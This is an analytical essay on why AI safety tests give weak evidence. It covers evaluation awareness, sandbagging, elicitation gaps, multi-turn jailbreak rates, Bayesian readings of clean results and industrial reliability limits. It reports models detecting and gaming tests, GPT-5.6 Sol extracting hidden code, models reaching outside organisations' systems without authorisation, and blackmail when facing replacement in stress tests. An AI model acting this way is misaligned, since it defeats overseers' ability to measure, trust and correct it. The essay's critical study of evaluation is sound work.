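The largest AI companies could pay for much longer tests, but a university group or a small non-profit often could not. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the human work in the 19,200-hour example cost $100 an hour, the total would be $1.92 million, or less than 1% of such a budget. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts spending on AI agents at $23,000 a day for an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile in October 2026, which would add up to $1.92 million in under three months.

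Companies appear to be spending more on safety. OpenAI counted 77% more contributions to safety and alignment research in September than in January, the largest absolute increase of any of its research categories. But this is the company's own count, and it measures activity rather than whether the tests have caught up with AI capability.

### No theory of what a model will be able to do

AI developers can't calculate how a model will behave before they build it, as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. They train a model towards a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it has learned. Even then, Bengio and colleagues explain, researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because the relevant information is spread across billions of adjustable numbers. Developers therefore can't quantify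 reliability as regulators often require in mature safety-critical industries.

Developers cannot predict a model's abilities from its design, so they have to extrapolate from past trends, and testers cannot be sure which tests to prepare while the model is still in training. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor basis for these forecasts because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge the models of several years from now. Time horizons avoid part of this problem, but a forecast based on them still assumes that progress will continue at the same pace.

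Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effects. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the biology trial, by contrast, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of participants with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Testers therefore can't correct for such errors by always assuming faster progress or always assuming slower progress.

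### The evidence dilemma

These delays leave governments with a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them comes slowly. A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule and find it hard to remove, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Bengio and colleagues trace the difficulty to four obstacles. Scientists don't understand the systems well enough to evaluate them reliably. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. Companies don't bear the full cost of harm to others, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Finally, public institutions move slowly. A major law typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and the technical standards that would support such a law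 are also late.

Rules based on computing power illustrate the risk of acting early. Some governments require extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount seemed a reasonable proxy for capability while most gains came from larger training runs. Developers can now also improve results by using more computing power after training, so a model may stay below the threshold and still become much more capable.

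The biology trial shows the risk of waiting. A government that wanted strong evidence in mid-2025 would have waited until February 2026 and then received an inconclusive answer about older models. It could order a larger trial of current models, but those models would probably be old too by the time the results came out.

There are usually options between a permanent rule and doing nothing. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. A company can remove such safeguards if later evidence shows they are unnecessary, so a mistaken safeguard does less harm than a mistaken law that takes years to change. But safeguards such as filters can also block legitimate biologists. Bengio and colleagues do not say which policy is best, but they report that China, the European Union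 and the United States have begun to require or encourage more disclosure and incident reporting, which could provide evidence sooner.

### Can AI keep testing up to speed?

The main counterargument is that AI can do the testing too. If better models are better testers, assessment might speed up along with the systems it covers.

AI systems are already used to help assess AI models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. By December 2026 OpenAI was using AI agents to search its models for misbehaviour, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. It had also tested its monitoring systems against simulated incidents in which AI agents tried to evade or disable them.

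Once a test exists, repeating it is quick. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs its own benchmarks on each new release. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Its test of safeguards against biological misuse covered 54 models, and the reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only a day apart. But researchers still write the benchmarks, and the attacks come from public competitions.

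Automation has helped less with the parts of assessment that require observing people, such as measuring how long a task takes a human or whether a model helps a novice. A model can estimate the results, but someone has to check those estimates against real attempts before anyone relies on them.

Testers also need ground truth, meaning a reliable way to know which answers are right. A computer can confirm that a program runs, but not that a beginner will keep cells alive for several weeks or that a research plan is good. Naam criticises a bias towards clear-cut tasks, and automated evaluation could add to it by producing many more tests whose answers are easy to check but few whose answers are hard to check.

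The remaining difficulty is knowing whether a model can be trusted to grade answers. In the METR update where models failed to design a single useful evaluation, they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's research agents sometimes produce work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Testers who use a model as a grader therefore have to check it first on answers that people have already marked. The check is worth repeating whenever the grader or the tested model changes, since a new model may make mistakes that are new to the grader.

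AI testers are most trustworthy when they find a problem that a person can verify. If an auditing agent produces a prompt that defeats a safeguard, an engineer can try the prompt, so the agent's general reliability hardly matters. It is much harder to use such agents to estimate how common these failures are. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI's auditing results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

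For testing to keep pace, automation would have to speed it up at least as much as it speeds up development. Suppose a new set of tasks takes twelve months, four for writing and running the software and eight for recruiting people, timing their attempts and checking the results. If AI cut the software work to nothing, the set would still take eight months. With horizons doubling every four months, horizons would grow fourfold in that time instead of eightfold, so the tests would be less outdated but still behind. The British government's testers have warned policymakers that monitoring, too, is advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

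## What does a clean test result show?

When a developer reports that its tests found nothing dangerous, either the model is safe in that respect or the tests missed a problem, even if they were run in time. A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. Breaking into a practice network once shows that the model can do it, while fifty failed attempts show only that it failed under those conditions.

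*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't demonstrate in tests. The other is that testers will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the full one appears. Both premises depend on how well people can measure and predict what AI can do.

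Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help people run romance scams, in which a fraudster feigns love to get money. It asks the chatbot 500 questions and gets no harmful answers. Five things have to be true before the company can conclude that the chatbot won't help a scammer:

- The questions measure willingness to help with fraud, and not merely a habit of refusing.
- The questions and the grading are sound, and the model hasn't seen the questions before.
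- The testers tried as hard as a determined scammer would.
- The model behaved as it would have with a real user.
- The test resembled the conversations that scammers actually have.

### Measuring the right property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as personality that they can't observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies the idea to AI and recommends that evaluators first decide whether their claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something they can check directly, such as whether a chatbot reveals a password. A construct is an abstract quality, such as honesty, that they have to measure through a stand-in. Evaluators should then state the claim explicitly, so that others can judge whether the evidence supports it.

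Many makers of AI benchmarks skip part of this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. They began with 46,114 articles, narrowed them down with a keyword search and a language model, and gave the remaining articles to 29 experts, who recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded.

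Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) often had contested definitions because they targeted qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others may struggle to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

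These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed a sample of 46 papers, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review covers academic benchmarks of all kinds, and developers' own safety tests could be better or worse.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be.

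By that definition, counting refusals is a poor measure of safety. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the paper's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every such question could get a high safety score but would give no support to a person in danger. Anthropic writes that with a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

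The paper therefore recommends testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones. A company that reported only the first score would make the model look perfectly safe without showing that it is useless.

Other tests ask a model to describe its values or say what it would do in an imagined situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such questionnaires may be ill-suited to systems in real use. Testers usually give the questionnaires to a language model without the tools and supporting software that let an agent act. A model that says it would never delete a customer's files might still delete them while trying to fix an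 error.

Even a valid count of failures leaves out how bad each failure is. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends accounting for severity instead of simply reporting how often a system fails. Two chatbots that each fail 2 questions out of 100 get the same score, even if one told two offensive jokes and the other gave working instructions for making two poisons.

### Sound questions and reliable grading

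A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely. On a safety test, a model might have learned to refuse a well-known harmful question without learning to refuse the same request when it is worded differently.

Reused questions can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

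Other flaws make a model look weaker than it is. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can be difficult for models. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a model may know the answer but lose the mark because of its formatting. The developer would then see a reassuringly low score even though the model has the knowledge.

Models also find loopholes in tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's November paper warns of the same problem in safety tests, where predictable questions or superficial grading can let a model pass without having the behaviour the test is meant to check for.

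Another AI model often grades the answers in a test. Anthropic warns that such graders can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers or models from their own developer. A grader might pass an answer that contains dangerous instructions because it also includes a warning. In separate guidance, Anthropic lists common faults in evaluations, including letting a model grade itself or related models and not checking its ratings against those of human reviewers.

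Those checks can give disappointing results. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging a research proposal is a different task from spotting a harmful answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often safety graders err.

### How hard the testers tried

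Weak elicitation can easily produce a clean result by accident. For example, a tester who had tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the standard harness would have underestimated its abilities.

The LessWrong post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because their tests don't bring out the models' full abilities, and that the companies share too little for outsiders to tell how large the error is. Its main complaint is that they usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially on biological weapons and hacking, where the scores often look high. The post doesn't establish that the models were dangerous, and a company may have good reasons to keep the details of a biology test secret. But unless a company explains what result would count as dangerous, readers have little way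 to check its claim that a model is safe.

Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers get it to solve 45%. The model is still below the limit if a skilled attacker with better tools could add 5 percentage points, but above it if the attacker could add 20. Readers therefore need an estimate of the elicitation gap, the difference between what the testers achieved and what a determined user could achieve.

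Uneven ability also makes a clean test result harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A person who fails at simple tasks will usually fail at hard ones too, but a model might not. Its failure on easy hacking exercises therefore rules out a real attack only if the exercises are easier than the attack for the model as well as for people.

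### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that it has become harder to test models reliably before release and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

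Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour. OpenAI has also said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic concedes that it measures this awareness imperfectly, so a low measured rate could mean that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely shows it.

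A model could also "sandbag", or do worse on purpose. According to Business Standard, Anthropic thinks a person could instruct a model to do this during a test for dangerous abilities, or the model could do it without being told. Seeming weak would help a model whose goal was to be released or to face less monitoring.

A deceptive model that recognises when it is being tested can greatly lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose it would misbehave in 90% of test runs if it believed they were real, but it recognises 60% of the runs as tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 36% of the runs. If it recognised 95% of them, it would misbehave in fewer than 5%. But recognising a test isn't proof of deception, because a harmless model may also notice the test and behave as it always does.

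Testers can respond by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and added realistic computer infrastructure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that the institute chose this setting because AI companies increasingly use their models for safety work, and a model that misbehaved there could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A realistic simulation probably provides better evidence than a questionnaire, but its designers still have to guess which details could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

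### The evaluation gap

Even if the model treats a test as real, the test may be unlike the situations in which people use the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system, then to several interacting systems. Each step adds things that can change the result.

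Many safety tests consist of a single question and answer, whereas real users hold conversations. Anthropic argued in a November paper that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In one of the paper's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem innocent, and the plan becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

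A small failure rate can grow quickly in a long exchange. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer to any one message, and the chances are independent, it has a 26% chance of giving at least one in a conversation of ten messages:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

The real figure could be higher, because a manipulative user adapts to each answer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, which sells security products, got past the safeguards of 15 leading models in 8–88% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 2–65% of single-message attacks.

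Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This method is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions, but the failure rate depends on the length of the conversation. A company could make its model look safer by cutting the test from ten messages to five.

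### Bayes' rule and the missing number

Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a dangerous property when the property is present. Testers catch a dangerous model only if all five conditions hold. If each condition held with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the test would have a sensitivity of 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% each, the sensitivity would be about 33%.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result:

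P(dangerous | clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the prior, the probability before the test that the model is dangerous; s is the test's sensitivity; and f is its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a harmless model.

If 100 of 1,000 models (10%) have a dangerous property, a test with a sensitivity of 90% detects 90 of them and misses 10. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and clears 855. Of the 865 models that test clean, 10 (1.2%) are dangerous. If the sensitivity were 20%, the test would miss 80 dangerous models, and a clean result would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 8.6% (80 of 935).

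The table gives the probability of danger after a clean result for three different priors, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%:

| Probability of danger before the test | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 18.4% | 26.5% |

Testers who don't know the sensitivity can't tell which column applies. Whichever one does, an optimist who starts at 1% will still think the model is safe, and a pessimist who starts at 30% may still be worried. The test can't settle their disagreement, so their conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand.

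If the sensitivity is as low as the false-alarm rate, dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. A clean result can even raise that probability slightly, because a deceptive model that recognises tests might answer more carefully than a harmless one and so pass more often. With a sensitivity of 1%, a clean result would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 10.4%.

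Extra tests help only if they don't share a weakness. Two clean results from independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 50%, would reduce a 10% prior to 3.0%. If the model can recognise both tests and behaves well in each, the second result leaves the probability at 5.5%, the same as after one test.

Testers can estimate a test's sensitivity by trying to find problems that colleagues have planted. Suppose colleagues secretly train a dangerous behaviour into ten models, and the testers catch nine. That suggests a sensitivity of about 90%, but ten models give only a rough estimate, and showing that a test rarely fails takes many more trials. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

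Searches sometimes miss real problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The AI-assisted search used to select those transcripts had overlooked some, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among the overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it, because it was not in them.

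### How Anthropic argues that its models are safe

Anthropic's August risk report includes a claim about a danger that its tests had not found. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which roughly means seriously harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour in most situations and that nobody has noticed. The report gives four supporting arguments:

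- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the specific training these models received produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the alignment assessment is the test, and the other three arguments mainly support a low prior. This is a legitimate way to reason. If the three arguments justified a prior of 5%, a clean assessment with a sensitivity of 50% would lower the probability to 2.7%. Even with a less sensitive test, the probability couldn't exceed 5% as long as dangerous models were no more likely to pass than harmless ones. But if the prior should have been 20%, the same clean assessment would lower the probability only to 11.6%. Readers who want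 to know whether "very unlikely" is justified therefore have to examine the arguments about training and earlier models at least as closely as the test results.

The arguments may also be less independent than they look. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models comes partly from testing them. If those models recognised the tests too, the argument from experience and the argument from the new assessment could both be wrong for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of this kind of mistake in safety research by AI agents. It argues that errors could go undetected, and that people could combine even correct findings into an overconfident assessment without any agent trying to deceive them.

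Anthropic lists similar weaknesses. It says it may have underestimated its models' evaluation awareness and their ability to act covertly, and that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its Mythos 5 model and the UK's AI Security Institute.

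Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, doesn't rely on behavioural tests alone. It also considers how people use the model, how the company monitored its training, and how well the model can keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down. A model that is bad at keeping secrets will find it hard to hide harmful aims. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require the model to misbehave during a test. But a model could deliberately do badly on a test of secret-keeping, so the evidence isn't completely independent of behavioural tests.

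The August report also rates it "somewhat likely" that, if its main claim were wrong, safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If that means 60%, a 3% probability of such misalignment would give a 1.2% chance that it exists and the safeguards fail, and a 12% probability would give a 4.8% chance. The safeguards reduce the risk in both cases, but the remaining risk still depends on the probability of misalignment, which is unknown.

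### Tests that exaggerate danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Among the 1,000 imaginary models, a test with a sensitivity of 90% correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so a third of its alarms are false. A test with a sensitivity of 20% correctly flags only 20 and wrongly flags the same 45, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. Testers can often investigate an alarm by reading what the model did and trying to reproduce it, but a clean result gives them no flagged behavior to examine.

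Biology tests may overstate the danger because they leave out the physical work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI writes that existing tests arguably fail to measure important physical obstacles to making a weapon, and that they aren't strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make one. The trial in which novices with language models struggled to complete laboratory tasks also suggests that the tests may overstate the danger. Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

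Researchers have a similar dispute over tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. In one Anthropic study, models in invented scenarios resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's criticism of such research. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that Anthropic had prominently stated that the result came from stress-testing and didn't represent normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the criticism shouldn't apply to all scheming evaluations.

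A stress test can show that a model will behave badly in at least one situation, but estimating how often ordinary users will meet that situation requires data on how people use the model. A developer might have good reason to fix the behaviour even if it is much rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

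## Why are current assurance tools judged not ready for industrial use of general-purpose AI?

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine want evidence that a machine is safe before people's lives depend on it. A company that builds a general-purpose model into an equally critical product needs evidence of similar quality, which current tools can rarely supply. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, finds that certification methods that cover one domain at a time don't suit large language models, whose uses are too varied and unpredictable. It adds that the available toolkits often don't meet the certification requirements of high-stakes sectors.

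### What industrial assurance supplies

Industrial assurance depends on a defined purpose, tolerable failure rates, repeatable tests, control of changes, competent assessors and clear liability. General-purpose AI is weak on all of them.

When a product has a defined purpose, engineers can treat any departure from its specification as a failure. Testers of a general-purpose model have to choose what counts as a failure, and their choice can change the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three definitions of failure, and only the broadest included gibberish. The study collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts. The Gemma model wrote almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers, while GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.10% of its answers.

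Safety-critical industries also put numbers on the failures they will tolerate. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues. In American aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturers sets the limit, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that even at that limit, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. AI companies set their own capability thresholds, and a buyer can't use them to work out how often the product will fail.

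Test results for AI are also hard to repeat. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts and test software can change a score considerably. The same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three tests in a row 84% of the time. Test facilities are immature as well. In 2026, models under evaluation at leading AI companies reached real systems belonging to outside organisations.

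When engineers want very high reliability, they change a trusted design as little as possible, so that they can test the new part and keep most of their confidence in the rest. AI developers can't do this when they train a new model, because training can alter its behaviour on any task.

Buyers also need to know whose judgement to trust and who will pay if it is wrong. RAi UK finds that there is still no clear way to approve the organisations that assess AI. Ziosi and colleagues add that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. Liability is unclear because several companies may have built parts of the same system. RAi UK says current rules leave many critical decisions to judges, who get little technical input.

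Certification in the older industries requires strong evidence, but it does not guarantee safety. In 2001, patients in Panama died from radiation overdoses caused by poorly engineered software in a therapy machine that American regulators had certified.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

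(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale.

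The table applies the rule to an AI product that people use a million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 173 | about 5,800 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

The first row matches the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. The bounds are the highest failure rates still compatible with seeing no failures, and the true rates may be far lower. But a buyer who needs no more than one failure in 10,000 uses would need at least about 30,000 tests, all without failure, to show this statistically. If one of the 30,000 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the testers would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1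 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, and that the grader notices every failure. Suppose a company runs 300 prompts 100 times each to reach 30,000 tests. If the model's failures depend mainly on the prompt, the company has in effect tested only 300 cases, and the bound is 1 in 100. Agents that work through long tasks are also harder to assess. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual formulas don't apply when an AI system's memory or tools link one task to the next. For example, an agent that saves a wrong address in its memory may send the next fifty letters to the wrong place.

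Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur calculates how well a clean result, in which no prompt produces harm, separates a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result lowers the odds that the model is the more harmful one by a factor of about 14. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it lowers them by only 23%. If the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds.

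Testers can save effort by concentrating on the cases most likely to go wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) studies how to measure accuracy of up to 99.999%. Ordinary random sampling would take about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. But the failures they found were highly concentrated. In one set of school mathematics problems, 82% of a model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers learned which values led to errors, tested those values more often, and corrected for the uneven sample. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs for an equally precise estimate.

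A saving that large would reduce 10 million runs to about 64,000. Kim and colleagues also found differences between models that would have looked equally good on a normal benchmark. One model failed 2.4 times as often as another, though both were more than 99.9% accurate. But they used small models and mathematics problems with known answers, and they left out cases where failures were too rare to study. The method has to find some failures before it can target the search, so it would be harder to use for a danger that has never appeared in a test, or one where experts disagree about which answers are harmful.

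### Ordinary software reached this limit first

Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software more than thirty years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would be too few for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

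The two NASA engineers then asked whether it would help to find and fix errors during testing. They took published results for six programs and assumed that the failure rate would keep falling at the same pace with each fix. One program would need 23 errors removed to meet the target. The last error was so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more modest example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. Testers first find the errors that cause frequent failures, and the remaining errors take longer and longer to appear.

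Even a long clean run says surprisingly little about the distant future. If engineers begin with no opinion about a program's reliability and then observe t₀ hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance of another t failure-free hours as:

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of running for 1,000 more and a 10% chance of running for 9,000 more. An engineer who claims much greater reliability therefore needs good reasons beyond the test.

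A developer's record with earlier products could provide such a reason, but it supports only modest claims. If an organisation has built n products with the same method and all succeeded, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for somebody who starts with no opinion. After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same problem arises when a company cites ten safe earlier models as evidence that a much more capable eleventh is safe.

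Some of these limits have since changed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They now worried instead about whether the test software was trustworthy and could recognise a wrong result. The same concern applies to language models. A company can quickly run 30,000 prompts in parallel, but it also needs 30,000 reliable judgements of the answers. If a grader overlooks one harmful answer in five, a clean result supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 8,000 on the rate of harmful answers, because the 30,000 tests then count as 24,000.

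One objection to this arithmetic is that airlines have flown software-controlled aircraft for decades, although nobody proved by testing that the software met the one-in-a-billion limit. Certifiers instead check that developers followed demanding procedures. Littlewood and Strigini criticised that approach as a substitute for evidence the industry couldn't obtain, and in 2011 they still found little hard data on how much such procedures improve reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software in one part but states in another that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

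Aircraft makers have never supplied a statistical proof, so it would be unfair to demand one from AI companies. But aircraft makers have other evidence, including simple designs, small changes between generations and long records of operation, and general-purpose models have little of this. Littlewood and Strigini also reject any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can prove, because the limit depends on the system. Some nuclear protection software, for example, can in principle consist of only a few lines of code.

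### What an update does to the evidence

An update can make a model safer but leave its buyer with weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose a company runs 30,000 tests without a failure, then retrains its model to fix an unrelated problem. It repeats 3,000 of the tests, again without a failure. The new tests alone support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than the bound from the original tests. The old tests still count to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, but the company would have to show that it does.

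Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with repairs to ordinary software. Most mathematical models of debugging assume every repair works, although a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the original. They see no way to become confident in a repaired program except by running it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

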